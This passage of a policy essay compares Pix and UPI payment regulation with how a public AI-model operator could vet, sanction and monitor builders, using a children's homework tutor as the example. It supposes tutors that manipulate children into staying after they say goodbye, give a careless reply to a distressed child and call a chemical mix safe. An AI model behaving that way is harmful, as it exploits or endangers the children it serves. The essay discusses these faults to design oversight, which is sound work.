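If the pilot's user limit is too low, it protects children from the product but never produces the record that would justify raising the limit. Suppose the operator wants to show that serious failures, such as a dangerous answer to a child in distress, occur in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. By the method used earlier for test conversations, that takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If 1,000 children each use the tutor four times a week, the pilot produces 4,000 conversations a week and needs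 seven and a half weeks. With only 100 children, it would need about a year and a half, by which time the company would probably have run out of money.

Without a limit, a tutor that failed seriously once in 10,000 conversations and had 50,000 children using it at the same rate would produce 20 serious failures a week, compared with about three in the whole pilot. The operator would still have to find those failures, which is harder than in payments, where a bank knows within hours that its settlement account is empty. A child who gets a bad answer may tell nobody, so the pilot is only worth running if the operator, or someone it trusts, reviews the conversations with the families' consent.

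Small builders could enter the pilot through a sponsor, such as an established educational publisher, a university or a public schools agency. The sponsor would check the builder's work, report problems to the operator and share responsibility for breaches. The operator should choose sponsors with enough staff to do this, as the BCB did when it ruled out the smallest institutions as sponsors. It should also let builders arrange a second sponsor in advance, so that a children's tutor stays available if a publisher goes bankrupt in the middle of term. A builder that can't find a sponsor should be able to pay for an independent audit instead. Otherwise, established publishers could keep out new competitors by declining to sponsor them.

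### Duties for hosting companies

Many builders would reach the public model through a cloud company or a software firm that manages their connection. That firm could hold the access keys of hundreds of builders, much as C&M sat between its clients and the BCB. If an employee of the firm sold a password, a criminal could use the model in the name of a company that runs a children's tutoring app. The criminal would get whatever access that company had earned, and the operator's records would wrongly attribute the criminal's activity to it.

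The BCB's security rules would also work well for an AI base model. A hosting company should keep each builder's key separate, and where possible the builder should sign its own requests with a key the host cannot access. The operator should watch for sudden changes in use. If the tutor normally sends its requests between school and bedtime, 50,000 requests at three in the morning should trigger a block and a phone call. The operator could also give every builder using an unaccredited host a low daily quota at first, similar to the BCB's payment limit, and raise it when the host passes an audit.

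From the beginning, the model's operator should apply equivalent rules to builders that connect directly. Brazil had to add these a few months later because it had written its first rules in response to the most recent attack.

These duties work only when the host needs something from the operator. A cloud company that rents out computers to run downloaded copies of the model doesn't need a key, so the operator would need a contract or a law to bind the company.

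### How AI developers check their customers

AI developers already use parts of this system. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its more advanced models through its programming interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to set up many accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also raised customers' usage limits as they spend more. This resembles the staged limits on WhatsApp, but a customer's payment history is almost no evidence of how that customer treats its own users.

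Developers have begun to check more than identity before giving users access to dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a programme that gives verified cybersecurity professionals access to capabilities it restricts for others. Z.AI similarly gave vetted security partners early access to GLM-5.3.

Anthropic's rules for products that serve minors come closest to what the tutor's operator would need. Since 2024, Anthropic has let companies build such products on its models if they add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, follow children's privacy laws, and tell users they are dealing with an AI. It said it would periodically audit some of these companies, so a company can launch before any audit and may never face one. This is defensible for a business with a huge number of customers, and it keeps entry costs low. A public operator has more reason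 to check before launch, because it would be putting the state's name behind a product for nine-year-olds.

### The tutor applies

Suppose a company with six employees wants to offer its homework tutor on the hosted model. It submits its registration, the identities of its two owners and a description of the product, including the ages of the children who will use it. The operator should be able to grant trial access within a day or two, because no child will use the tutor yet and the quota is small. The company then builds its app and tests it on adults.

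Before the pilot, the operator runs its hidden test conversations and installs the app to look for features such as bedtime notifications. The company has no track record, so it asks an educational publisher to sponsor it. The publisher reviews the maths lessons and the tutor's instructions, agrees to report problems, and charges a fee. The company's hosting provider isn't accredited yet, so the operator also sets a daily quota just large enough for 1,000 children.

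In the fifth week, the tutor gives a careless answer to a girl who says nobody would miss her. The operator stops new sign-ups while the company finds the cause, which turns out to be a batch of role-play stories in the training data. Existing users can keep doing fractions, but the app responds to any conversation about distress with a fixed message containing a helpline number and alerts a trained adult. After retraining, the tutor retakes the product test, and the count of clean conversations restarts at zero because the earlier ones came from a different version.

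About eight weeks later, the tutor has its 30,000 clean conversations. The operator removes the user limit and the sponsor's duties end, but the quota stays until the hosting provider passes its audit or the company moves to a provider that has passed. Getting from the first application to full access takes perhaps five or six months, a long time for six people to pay themselves without many customers. A public operator that wants small builders to connect might have to waive its usage fees during the pilot or subsidise the sponsor.

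If the company had downloaded the model instead, it could have skipped all of this and launched on the first day. The operator could still offer it the same tests and let it display a mark of approval if it passed. If schools refused to buy tutors without the mark, the company would have a commercial reason to take tests that the operator has no technical way to require.

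## Penalising participants that break the rules

A firm that passes the entry checks may still break the rules later. When the BCB finds a breach in Pix, it can order the firm to correct the problem before imposing a penalty. The BCB added this stage to get faster corrections, according to Tudo Em Dia's *BC altera regras sobre infrações e penalidades de participantes do Pix*.

### From a notice to exclusion

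Imagine a payment firm that has registered thousands of Pix keys under names that don't match the federal tax records. The BCB can respond in six steps:

1. It sends the firm a notice that describes the breach and sets a deadline for correcting it.
2. It can ask for a plan, with dates, to correct the breach and keep it from happening again. Since April 2026 it can also require an independent auditor to report on whether the corrections worked.
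3. If the firm misses the deadline, the BCB can fine it for each calendar day until it proves that it has complied, for up to 60 days.
4. If the firm still hasn't complied after 60 days, the BCB can suspend it from Pix as a precaution.
5. To punish the breach itself, the BCB opens a formal case in which the firm can defend itself. The case can end in a warning or a fine.
6. If the firm repeats a breach for which the BCB has already fined it, the BCB can exclude it from Pix.

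Under the rules that applied when Pix opened, a firm facing a formal case had ten days to answer the charge and ten more to appeal, and an appeal put the penalty on hold. The BCB can suspend a firm much sooner if the firm endangers Pix. In 2025, it did this to firms that had received money stolen through C&M.

The BCB has also promised in advance not to punish some breaches. Banco Central do Brasil's *Central Bank Resolution No. 546* (2026) grants an amnesty for breaches of Article 121, the duty to trace stolen money, from 2 February to 10 May 2026. The BCB can't open a case about them later. The timetable that Banco Central do Brasil gave the Pix Forum shows why it chose those dates. Firms could use the old and new functions side by side until 10 May, and the BCB planned to switch the old one off the next day.

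### How the BCB calculates a fine

The BCB set out its first formula in Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 305/2020–BCB* (2020). It started with a base value for the type of breach and multiplied it by the sum of two weights:

*fine = base value × (weight for type of institution + weight for share of Pix)*

The base value was R$50,000 for breaches such as failing to tell customers about fees, and R$100,000 for breaches such as using DICT for a purpose the rules don't allow. It was R$1 million for the most serious breaches, such as knowing that fraud was rising and taking no effective action.

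The weight for type of institution ranged from 0.5 for an unlicensed payment firm to 25 for a bank in one of the largest banking groups. A licensed payment institution had a weight of 3. The weight for share of Pix ranged from 0.5, for firms with up to 0.5 percent of the payments SPI handled, to 25, for firms with more than 5 percent.

| Participant | Sum of weights | Fine at the R$50,000 base | Fine at the R$1 million base |
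|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed firm with a tiny share | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | R$50,000 | R$1 million |
| Licensed payment institution with over 5 percent | 3 + 25 = 28 | R$1.4 million | R$28 million |
| Bank in the largest class with over 5 percent | 25 + 25 = 50 | R$2.5 million | R$50 million |

The BCB then added 20 percent for each aggravating factor, such as deceit or an attempt to profit from the breach, up to a total of 50 percent. The largest possible fine for one breach was therefore R$75 million. The BCB took off 20 percent if the firm had repaired the damage before the first decision. It took off 30 percent if the firm had corrected the breach before the BCB detected it, which rewards firms that look for their own mistakes.

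The formula could be harsh at the bottom of the scale. A R$1 million fine equalled the minimum capital that the BCB then required of an unlicensed firm.

### The 2025 penalty manual

The Banco Central do Brasil (BCB) replaced its penalty manual in September 2025. According to its *Fórum Pix, 26ª Reunião Plenária* (2025), the BCB added warnings for less harmful breaches and divided fines into ranges that take account of what a firm can afford. It also capped the total fines from a single case and moved the judging of cases to another department. For one kind of breach, the range is R$100,000 to R$300,000 before weighting, according to the BCB's penalty decision *Decisão 1593/2025–BCB/DERAD* (2025).

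The BCB still applies the old manual to breaches committed while it was in force, unless the new one is more lenient. For some time, two firms could therefore face different penalties for the same breach committed a few weeks apart.

The new manual drops suspension as a punishment, although the BCB can still suspend a firm as a precaution. This makes sense because a suspension also cuts off the firm's customers. That protects them when the firm is dangerous, but suspending a firm that has already corrected its breach would deprive them of Pix for up to 60 days for no benefit.

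### What the daily fine adds up to

The daily fine, which the BCB introduced in the same month, starts at R$10,000 and rises with a firm's total assets to as much as R$200,000. Over 60 days, a firm at the base rate would pay R$600,000 and a firm at the top rate R$12 million.

A fine of R$600,000 is 12 percent of the capital of a firm that holds only the minimum R$5 million. A fine of R$12 million would barely affect a large firm. The parent company of Nubank, Brazil's largest digital bank, had revenue of about US$11.5 billion (roughly R$60 billion) in 2024, including its business in Mexico and Colombia, so it took in R$12 million in less than two hours. For a firm of that size, the suspension that can follow is a much greater threat than the fine.

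The daily fine also does little to discourage the original breach. A firm that corrects the problem by the deadline in the notice pays no daily fine, however long the breach lasted before the BCB found it. The formal case therefore has to deter breaches, which it can do only if firms expect the BCB to open one.

It's hard to tell how often the BCB penalises Pix participants. It publishes decisions in individual cases, but its presentations to the Pix Forum in October 2025 and March 2026 don't give totals for warnings, fines or exclusions. An operator that wants its penalties to deter other firms should publish a yearly count of each kind, along with the breaches that led to them.

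### Exclusion from Pix

In 2020 the BCB could exclude a firm for a single breach that seriously harmed Pix, or for leaving a fine unpaid more than 30 days after it was due. The 2025 manual aims exclusion at firms that repeat a breach after being fined for it.

The likely reason is that exclusion does so much damage to people who have done nothing wrong, which makes it reasonable to try a fine first. If the BCB excludes a payment firm, its customers can't use Pix from their accounts there, and shops have to replace their printed QR codes. The 2020 manual required an excluded firm to tell its users immediately and to close its contracts with shops or transfer them to another participant.

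Under the new approach, the BCB can exclude a firm only if the firm repeats the same kind of breach. This is a weakness, because a firm that broke ten different rules once each might never qualify. The BCB would then have to rely on fines and precautionary suspension.

Banco Central do Brasil also made excluded firms wait 60 months before reapplying, up from 12. This was one of several stricter conditions for taking part, which the bank justified by saying that growing fraud had exposed weaknesses in some participants' procedures. A firm could return after a year with the same managers and many of the same customers, but most of those customers will have gone elsewhere after five years, so the owners can't treat exclusion as a temporary setback.

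On 18 September 2026 the BCB ended the 30-day period that excluded firms had before leaving Pix. It now disconnects a firm as soon as it communicates the final decision, Bahia Notícias reported. The BCB wanted to reduce the risk to Pix. A firm that knows it is about to lose its business has little reason to spend money on security, and a dishonest one could use the 30 days to move stolen funds.

Customers lose that month too. The BCB kept a more gradual exit for firms that leave for other reasons. A firm that can't prove it has enough capital gets an extra 30 days, so that customers can easily withdraw their money. If the BCB puts a firm into liquidation, it suspends the firm from Pix at once, but the liquidator has 30 days to ask for an orderly exit.

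### India and Paytm Payments Bank

NPCI usually acts against a UPI app through the app's sponsor bank. In its May 2025 circular limiting balance checks, NPCI warned that firms breaking the limits could face restricted access, penalties or a ban on adding customers. A ban on new customers is a useful intermediate step because it limits the firm's growth while letting existing users keep paying. NPCI can also remove a bank or an app from UPI, but only the RBI can restrict a bank's wider business.

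The RBI penalised Paytm Payments Bank in 2024. The bank held deposits and wallets for users of Paytm, then the third-largest UPI app. Paytm's founder owned 51 percent of the bank, and One97 Communications, the company behind the app, owned the rest.

In March 2022 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) barred Paytm Payments Bank from taking new customers and ordered an audit of its computer systems. In October 2023 it fined the bank Rs 53.9 million, partly for failing to properly check who its customers were. On 31 January 2024 the RBI went further. It cited persistent non-compliance and ordered the bank to stop accepting deposits and wallet top-ups after 29 February, a deadline it later moved to 15 March. Customers could still withdraw or spend the money they had.

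One97 estimated that the order would reduce its annual operating profit by Rs 3–5 billion in the worst case. Even the lower figure is more than 55 times the fine. One97's shares fell by 20 percent, the stock exchange's daily limit, on each of the next two trading days.

The order also threatened the Paytm app, because the app reached UPI through this bank. In late February the RBI asked NPCI to consider letting One97 keep running it as a third-party app connected through other banks. NPCI agreed on 14 March, one day before the deadline, and Axis Bank, HDFC Bank, State Bank of India and Yes Bank took over the connection. Yes Bank also took over the existing UPI IDs ending in "@paytm", so people could keep receiving payments at the same address. Over the following months, Paytm moved its users to new IDs at the four banks.

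Paytm could not add new UPI users until NPCI gave permission in October 2024. Its share of UPI payments fell from about 13 percent in January 2024 to about 8 percent in May. The users who left could install another app and pay the same people and shops.

The RBI could impose a severe penalty because users could be moved to other banks, although nobody had arranged this when it issued the order. If NPCI had needed another month to approve the four banks, tens of millions of people might have lost their usual way of paying. An operator that may have to exclude a large firm should decide in advance how it will move the firm's users.

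### Sanctions for builders

Just as the BCB treats the Pix regulation as a contract, the operator of a public AI model could put a range of sanctions into its access agreement with builders, without waiting for a new law. Their effect on the homework tutor would depend on which version the company used:

| Sanction | Hosted tutor | Downloaded tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The company learns what to fix and by when | The same |
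| Limit on use or on new users | Fewer children are exposed to the fault | No effect |
| Suspended access key | The tutor stops immediately | No effect |
| Loss of certification | Schools and parents may leave | The same, if the tutor had a certificate |
| Payment under the contract | The company loses money | The same, if the company accepted the terms |

Suppose the operator finds that the tutor invents reasons for children to stay after they have said goodbye. It could send the company a warning with a two-week deadline and stop it from signing up new children in the meantime. The operator should limit the number of children rather than the speed of the answers, since slower answers would mostly hurt children trying to finish their homework.

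If the company ignores the warning, the operator could suspend its access key, the code that identifies the company's requests. But doing this at five in the afternoon may cut off thousands of children halfway through an exercise. The operator of a hosted model has a gentler option that NPCI lacks. It could add its own instructions above the company's, telling the model to help with the current exercise and say goodbye when asked. The children would keep a plain version of the tutor while the company fixed its version.

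When a fault is dangerous, suspension should come before the hearing. The hearing has to follow quickly, because a mistaken suspension can cost a company more than any fine. If 50,000 families each pay €5 a month, the company earns €250,000 a month, or about €8,300 a day. A 60-day suspension would cost it €500,000.

Fines are harder for a model's operator to justify than for a central bank. Ordinary contract damages compensate the operator for its own loss, but the operator may lose nothing when a tutor manipulates a child. The agreement would therefore need to set a payment for each kind of breach. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, but they don't always require a financial loss. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, even though the parking company had lost no money.

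The operator can estimate how large the payment has to be. Suppose a manipulative trick raises the tutor's revenue by 4 percent, or €10,000 a month, for six months, so the company gains €60,000. If the operator catches half of such tricks, the payment has to exceed €120,000, because the company expects to pay it only half the time. If the operator catches one in ten, the payment has to exceed €600,000, which might bankrupt the company. Better testing would catch more tricks, so the operator could charge less.

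The BCB's formula made fines higher for large institutions, which suits a payment system because a failure at a large bank affects many people. But a company with six employees can have 50,000 children using its AI tutor. The operator should therefore weight fines by how many people use the product and how vulnerable they are, then check separately that the company can afford the fine.

### Why exclusion frightens a payment firm

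All of these sanctions depend partly on the threat of exclusion, since a company that doesn't mind leaving can ignore a warning. The threat works in payments if four things are true:

1. Customers expect the firm to offer what the operator controls.
2. The firm can't get it from anyone else.
3. Losing it would cost the firm more than obeying the rules.
4. The operator is willing to exclude the firm.

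Customers in Brazil expect payment firms to offer Pix. Galipolo (2026), the president of the BCB, told a banking technology conference that about half of the country's active companies use it. He also showed a survey in which 80 percent of people trusted Pix, compared with 76 percent for the Catholic Church. A payment firm without Pix could still offer cards or other transfers, but no rival network would let its customers pay everyone who uses Pix. For most firms, losing access to Pix would be far worse than obeying a rule about screens or fraud reports.

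The operator's willingness to exclude is the most doubtful of the four. If the BCB excluded a large bank, it would be removing a firm that it had required to join, and millions of customers would suffer. A very large bank may reasonably doubt that the BCB would do this, so the threat is more convincing to small and medium-sized firms. The Paytm case suggests that a regulator can also act against a big firm, provided other banks can take over its users.

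### Why a builder might just leave

If the operator of a publicly owned AI model excludes a company that sells a homework tutor, the company's engineers can connect the app to a private company's model or download an open one. Parents who bought the tutor probably neither know nor care which model it uses, and would notice the change only if the tutor got worse, so the company can switch models without losing its users. By contrast, a payment app excluded from UPI can't switch to another network, and its users can easily move to another app.

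The company would still lose money by leaving. Suppose the public model is €6,000 a month cheaper for it than the best alternative, and switching would take €36,000 of engineering and testing, or €3,000 a month spread over a year. Leaving would then cost the company €9,000 a month in the first year. It would accept a rule that costs it €5,000 a month but leave over one that costs €10,000, the amount it would lose by giving up the manipulative trick.

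The threat of exclusion can therefore enforce a rule only if following it would hurt a builder less than leaving. The builders with the most to gain from manipulation would leave first. The operator might then report high compliance among the remaining builders while more children used manipulative tutors built on other models.

Private model companies could refuse to serve builders that the public operator had excluded, and some already have their own rules for products that serve children. But they compete for customers, so they might not all agree to do this, and a shared blacklist could raise problems under competition law. Nobody can withhold an open model from a builder that already has a copy.

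### Ways to make leaving more expensive

The operator could subsidise builders that follow its rules. A subsidy of €2,000 a month would raise the tutor company's cost of leaving from €9,000 to €11,000, just enough to make it give up the trick. Subsidising 500 builders would cost €12 million a year, and much of that would go to companies that would have obeyed anyway. A private supplier could also cancel out the subsidy with a discount. Subsidies are probably most useful for small companies that want to comply but can't afford the testing.

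Public procurement is much stronger where the state is a major customer. If state schools provide 40 percent of the tutor company's revenue, they pay it €100,000 a month, ten times what the trick earns. Schools could require every tutor they buy to pass the operator's tests, whichever model it uses. The company might then sell schools a version that passes the tests and sell parents a manipulative one, so the contract should cover everything it sells for children. Procurement would have little effect on a company that sells only to families.

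A certificate can reach those companies if parents look for it. In the example, the trick adds 4 percent to revenue, so the threat of losing the certificate works if losing it would cut revenue by more than 4 percent. That seems achievable for a children's product with a well-known mark, but not with one parents have never heard of. The operator would need a public list of certified tutors and the power to stop anyone else from using the mark. The BCB protected its own brand from the start, with a 2020 manual that set a base fine of R$1 million for misusing the Pix brand in a way that put the system's reputation at risk.

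A general law closes the gap most directly, because it applies whichever model a company uses. The EU's AI Act already bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies. The tutor company's turnover is €3 million a year, so it would face at most €210,000, which is more than the €120,000 needed to deter the trick if the authorities caught half of such cases.

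But keeping a child working on fractions for another ten minutes probably isn't "significant harm", so a regulator might have no case. Lawmakers could write a narrower rule for children's tutors, such as a ban on tutors inventing reasons for a child to stay after the child says goodbye. A state could do that without owning a model, but owning one would help it write and enforce the rule, because the operator would have tests that already worked on real tutors and, for hosted products, records of what the tutor told the child.

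## Stopping fraud and returning stolen money

The BCB can fine or exclude a payment firm, but most people who steal through Pix are only customers of such firms or borrow a customer's account. Instant payments suit thieves because the money arrives within seconds, the settlement is final, and they can send the money on immediately. Card networks, by contrast, let a customer's bank reverse a charge weeks later.

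Thieves steal money in two main ways. In an account takeover, the thief gets into Ana's account and makes the payment himself. In a scam, Ana makes the payment because someone has lied to her, perhaps by posing as her bank or her daughter. A password or fingerprint check can stop a takeover but not a scam, because in a scam Ana is making the payment herself, on her own phone.

### How much fraud there is

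Brazilians will dispute almost 39 million Pix payments in 2026, according to a projection by the anti-scam company Silverguard in InfoMoney's *Brasil fechará 2026 com quase 39 milhões de contestações de Pix* (2026). These are complaints, and banks rejected most of those they received in 2025. The number also depends on how easy complaining is. Silverguard's *Estudo Golpes com Pix* (2024) gives only 2.5 million requests for 2023, before apps had to include a dispute button.

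The disputes that banks accept are a better guide. In an average month in the first eight months of 2025, banks received 1.3 million disputes and accepted at most about 360,000, or roughly one for every 18,000 Pix payments. Losses were about R$4.9 billion in 2024, or R$19 in every R$100,000 sent, according to central bank data reported in the Brazilian press.

Many victims never complain to their bank. Silverguard cites a survey that put one year's combined losses from Pix scams and fake bills at R$25.5 billion. Silverguard thinks the true number of Pix scams could be up to three times the number reported, though it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

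India's government told parliament that there were about 1.26 million UPI frauds, worth Rs 9.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. That is one payment in 147,000, and about Rs 4 in every Rs 100,000 paid. Pix's fraud rate appears eight times as high, but the gap may reflect differences in reporting as much as in fraud, because India's figure covers cases that banks reported to the RBI, while Brazil's starts with customers' complaints.

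### How Pix returns money

Since November 2021, Pix has had a special return mechanism, known as MED from its Portuguese initials. Under the first version, if Ana paid R$1,000 to a swindler, it worked like this:

1. Ana complained to her bank, which opened a notice in DICT.
2. The swindler's bank blocked whatever was left in his account, up to the amount of the claim.
3. It had up to seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent.
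4. If it agreed that it was, Ana's bank had 72 hours to ask for the money.
5. The swindler's bank returned what it had blocked, and DICT marked him as a fraudster.

The mechanism covers fraud, scams and technical failures by institutions, but not cases where a payer regrets a purchase, types the wrong amount or picks the wrong key.

The second step was the weak one because thieves usually move stolen money within minutes, often through mule accounts, which other people open or lend for the purpose. By the time a complaint like Ana's arrived, the first account was often empty. In 2025 banks recovered an average of 9.3 percent of the disputed value, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The recovery rate for real fraud was probably somewhat higher, because the disputed value presumably includes claims that banks rejected.

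### Following the money

In the new version, Ana's bank opens a recovery case and DICT follows the money from account to account. DICT ignores payments below a minimum size and limits the number of payments it follows, the time between money entering an account and leaving it, and the length of the chain. An algorithm then picks the payments most likely to have carried the stolen money, and DICT sends a notice to each bank that received one. Those banks block the money and have up to seven days to accept or reject the notice.

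The central bank explained the return stage to participants with an example in which a thief takes 1,000. DICT first requests the money from the account the victim paid, but it is empty. The second account yields 200, the third nothing and the fourth 50. The fifth bank has blocked 800, but DICT requests only the 750 still missing. The victim gets everything back, whereas the old version would have returned nothing.

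The search can only estimate where the money went. If a mule already has R$2,000 of his own and receives R$500 of Ana's, nobody can say whose money he spends next. He might also spend it at an honest shop. DICT therefore requests returns only from people whose banks have confirmed fraud, and only if an unbroken chain of confirmed payments links them to the original payment. If the shop's bank finds no fraud, the shop keeps its money and DICT requests no returns further along that chain.

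The new version became compulsory on 2 February 2026, but in August the BCB still had to clarify that tracing beyond the first account had been running since 11 May, as Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) reported. The BCB also moved an extra step of communication between institutions from August to 26 October. Máximo (2026), in *Nova regra do Pix amplia prazo para contestar golpe*, sets out the two deadlines that matter most to users, which are the first and last in this table:

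| Who has to act | Deadline in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A victim asking for money back | 80 days from the original payment |
| A bank deciding whether a payment was fraudulent | 7 days |
| The victim's bank, to start the returns | 72 hours after the analysis |
| A recipient disputing a wrongful return | 80 days from the return (30 days before 1 September 2026) |

DICT closes the case if the victim's bank doesn't start the returns in time. According to Itabira Online, a regional news site, the BCB expects victims to get money back within 11 days of complaining if the banks find money to return.

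It isn't yet clear how much more money the tracing recovers. In March 2026 the Banco Central do Brasil was still developing indicators of how well it works. Simply comparing the new recovery rate with the 9.3 percent could also mislead, because banks have rejected a larger share of claims since the dispute button arrived. The rate could therefore fall even if the tracing works well. The central bank would do better to publish the share recovered from confirmed frauds.

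### Stopping a payment before the money leaves

The recipient's bank can also block a payment it suspects is fraudulent before anyone complains. It can hold the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates, then return it to the payer or release it to the recipient. Since September 2025, banks have been able to block payments to businesses as well as individuals. Shinohara reported that the BCB still had improvements to the block on its agenda on 26 November 2026.

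Device registration mainly protects against account takeovers. Since November 2024, people using a phone or computer not registered with their bank can send at most R$200 per payment and R$1,000 a day. A thief who has Ana's password but not her phone can take at most R$1,000 on the first day, however much is in her account. The limit doesn't help if he steals her unlocked phone or talks her into paying.

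Some banks try to prevent scams by showing a warning before the customer confirms a payment. The bank might warn her that she has never paid this person before, that the amount is unusually high, or that several banks have reported the recipient. The Banco Central do Brasil describes these warnings as the banks' own initiative, though it has been working on common rules for them. A warning gives the customer a moment to think, which a swindler tries to prevent by insisting that she pay at once.

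### Fraud markings and wrong markings

When a bank confirms that a customer has committed fraud, DICT stores a marking against his tax number and Pix key. The bank that made the marking must then refuse all his Pix payments except returns, and can't register new keys for him. Since October 2025, DICT has also stopped returning his details when someone looks up his key at that bank, so nobody can pay him there by key.

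Other banks can look up how many reports and confirmed frauds DICT holds under his tax number and use this in their own checks, but they don't have to block him. This is a sensible compromise, because if one bank's decision closed all of a person's accounts, a single mistake could leave them unable to buy food.

Máximo describes a scam in which a customer pays a shop, says he sent the money by accident and asks the shopkeeper to send it to a different Pix key. He then tells his bank that the first payment was a fraud. If the banks believe him, the shopkeeper loses the money twice. She can avoid this by using the return button on the original payment. The BCB extended the deadline for disputing a wrongful return mainly to protect people in her position.

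Tracing created another kind of mistake. In the BCB's example, one bank in the chain rejects its notice, which breaks the link to a later account. That account's holder still gets a marking because her bank has accepted its notice, even though nobody can ask her to return anything. The BCB changed this in June 2026. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual Operacional do Diretório de Identificadores de Contas Transacionais (DICT)* (2026), DICT now cancels the later notices when a rejection breaks the chain. This should spare some innocent people but also let some mules escape.

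BS2's *Fraud identification*, a Brazilian bank's guide for software developers, explains that a bank can cancel a marking it made. Someone who is wrongly marked therefore has to persuade the bank that accused her. If it refuses, she can complain to the BCB or go to court, but she may be unable to use Pix at that bank in the meantime. Since May 2024, a bank has also had to report its own customer for a marking if it cancels the customer's claim and concludes that the customer acted in bad faith.

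Even a very accurate fraud check would make many mistakes on Pix, which handled 79.8 billion payments in 2025. If it wrongly flagged one payment in 10,000, it would flag about 8 million honest payments a year, or 22,000 a day. Even if it also caught every one of the roughly 4.4 million frauds implied by a rate of one in 18,000, nearly two-thirds of the payments it flagged would be honest.

This is why the response to a flag matters so much. Holding a payment to a plumber for an hour is a nuisance, but marking him as a fraudster could put him out of business. A bank can reasonably use a rough automatic check to hold a payment, but it should have a person look at the evidence before it marks anyone as a fraudster.

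### What India does differently

India blocked a common scam by removing the feature it relied on. UPI used to let anyone send another person a "collect" request for money, which the recipient could approve just by entering a PIN. Swindlers sent these requests and told victims that entering the PIN would bring money in. NPCI capped collect requests between individuals at Rs 2,000 in 2019 and ended them on 1 October 2025. Merchants can still send collect requests.

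NPCI could block collect requests between individuals without having to judge anyone's intentions, because its switch can identify them by message type. People lost a convenient way to ask friends for their share of a bill. A swindler can still persuade Alice to send him money, but he can no longer use a collect request to make her approve a payment she thinks is coming to her.

Indian authorities also share warnings. In May 2025 the telecoms department launched a score that rates phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk, based on police reports and other data. The next month, the RBI told banks to build the score into their systems. PhonePe declines payments to numbers rated very high risk. NPCI separately gives banks a machine-learning system that can raise an alert or decline a payment.

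The RBI's innovation subsidiary built MuleHunter.AI to find mule accounts. It looks for patterns typical of them, such as many small payments from strangers, with the money leaving almost at once. Catching a mule account early does more good than tracing one payment, because a thief may use the same account for dozens of victims.

A victim of UPI fraud can complain through her app or her bank, and can go to the RBI's ombudsman if the bank hasn't settled the complaint within 30 days. In urgent cases she can call 1930, a national helpline connected to the police and the banks. The helpline passes the details to the bank that received the money. That bank tries to hold the money and reports where any of it has already gone. By late 2025 the government credited this system with saving more than Rs 71 billion since 2021, across all kinds of online financial fraud.

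The holds have also hurt honest people. Indian courts have heard many cases from traders whose entire accounts were frozen because a customer had paid them a small sum that the police linked to a fraud. Pix limits this damage by blocking only the disputed amount.

### Who bears the loss

MED returns only the money that banks can find, and nobody has to cover the rest. Pix's rules do hold an institution responsible for fraud caused by failures in its own risk controls, but the victim may have to prove the failure in court. In 2022 the São Paulo state court advised its judges to hold banks liable for such scams when the account activity was unusual, as Nunes reported in the newspaper *Diário do Noroeste*. Ana would have a fairly good case over her late-night payment of R$3,000.

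The BCB is stricter about errors than about fraud. If a bank wrongly sends an automatic payment, such as one for a gym subscription, it must use its own funds to repay its customer any money it can't recover. This rule is easier to justify because the bank plainly caused the loss.

In India, the RBI's 2017 rules protected customers well against account takeovers. If neither the customer nor the bank was at fault and she reported the loss within three working days, she paid nothing. If she took four to seven, her share was capped at between Rs 5,000 and Rs 25,000, depending on the account. But a customer who had given away her PIN bore the loss until she reported it, and one who had approved the payment herself usually got nothing. In February 2026 the RBI announced a plan to compensate victims of small frauds up to Rs 25,000. It also raised the possibility of delaying some payments.

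The United Kingdom went much further in October 2024, by requiring payment firms to reimburse most scam victims.

| | Thief takes over the account | Victim is tricked into paying |
|---|---|---|
| Pix | The bank if its controls failed, otherwise the victim, less what MED recovers | The same, though a failure is harder to prove |
| UPI under the 2017 rules | The bank if the customer wasn't at fault and reported quickly | Usually the victim |
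| UK bank transfers | Usually the victim's bank | The two payment firms, half each, up to £85,000 |

The British split is attractive because the recipient's bank opened the thief's account and is often best placed to notice him. A bank that pays half of every loss has a strong reason to look for mules. But customers may take less care, or invent scams, if someone else pays. Britain allows exceptions for gross carelessness and lets firms deduct up to £100 from each claim. India's plan, with its low ceiling, would give customers more reason to be careful but would do little for someone who lost her savings.

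### Reporting incidents with the tutor

Suppose the homework tutor wrongly tells an eleven-year-old that two cleaning products are safe to mix for a science experiment, and her father notices the smell. The operator of the public model needs to know quickly, because other children may be getting the same answer.

The tutor should have a report button, but Brazil's experience suggests that most reports would concern things like a wrong answer in long division or a dislike of the tutor's tone. The company should sort the reports and send the operator only those involving serious harm or a likely breach of the rules. The operator could require the company to forward reports of physical danger, sexual content or a child in distress within 24 hours, and to send a monthly count of the rest. The operator should also let families report to it directly, in case the company delays or withholds a complaint.

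A useful report would include:

- the time of the conversation and its reference number
- the versions of the model and of the company's instructions
- what the tutor wrote, and what happened as a result
- what the company has done so far.

The operator should also publish totals. The BCB releases monthly data on fraud reports, return requests and the sums involved, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for programmers. It has also published notices about individual incidents, such as the one discussed below. Parents and schools could use similar figures for tutors, though a high count might only mean that a company makes reporting easy. Ranking companies by number of reports would therefore reward those that make reporting difficult.

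### Tracing an answer and withdrawing a version

To trace the dangerous answer, the operator has to have kept the right records before anyone complains. In the hosted version, it can give every answer a reference number and store it with the company's identity, the model version and the version of the instructions. When the father reports the conversation, the operator could then:

1. Look up the reference number to find the exact version of the tutor.
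2. Put the same question to that version many times, to see how often it gives the dangerous answer.
3. Put the question to the base model without the company's training or instructions.
4. Search other conversations with the faulty version for similar answers.
5. Ask the company to warn the families concerned.

The second and third steps are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the tutor gives the dangerous answer 40 times in 1,000 and the base model gives it twice, the company's changes probably caused most of the problem. If both give it about 40 times, the fault is in the base model, and the operator has to check every other product that uses it.

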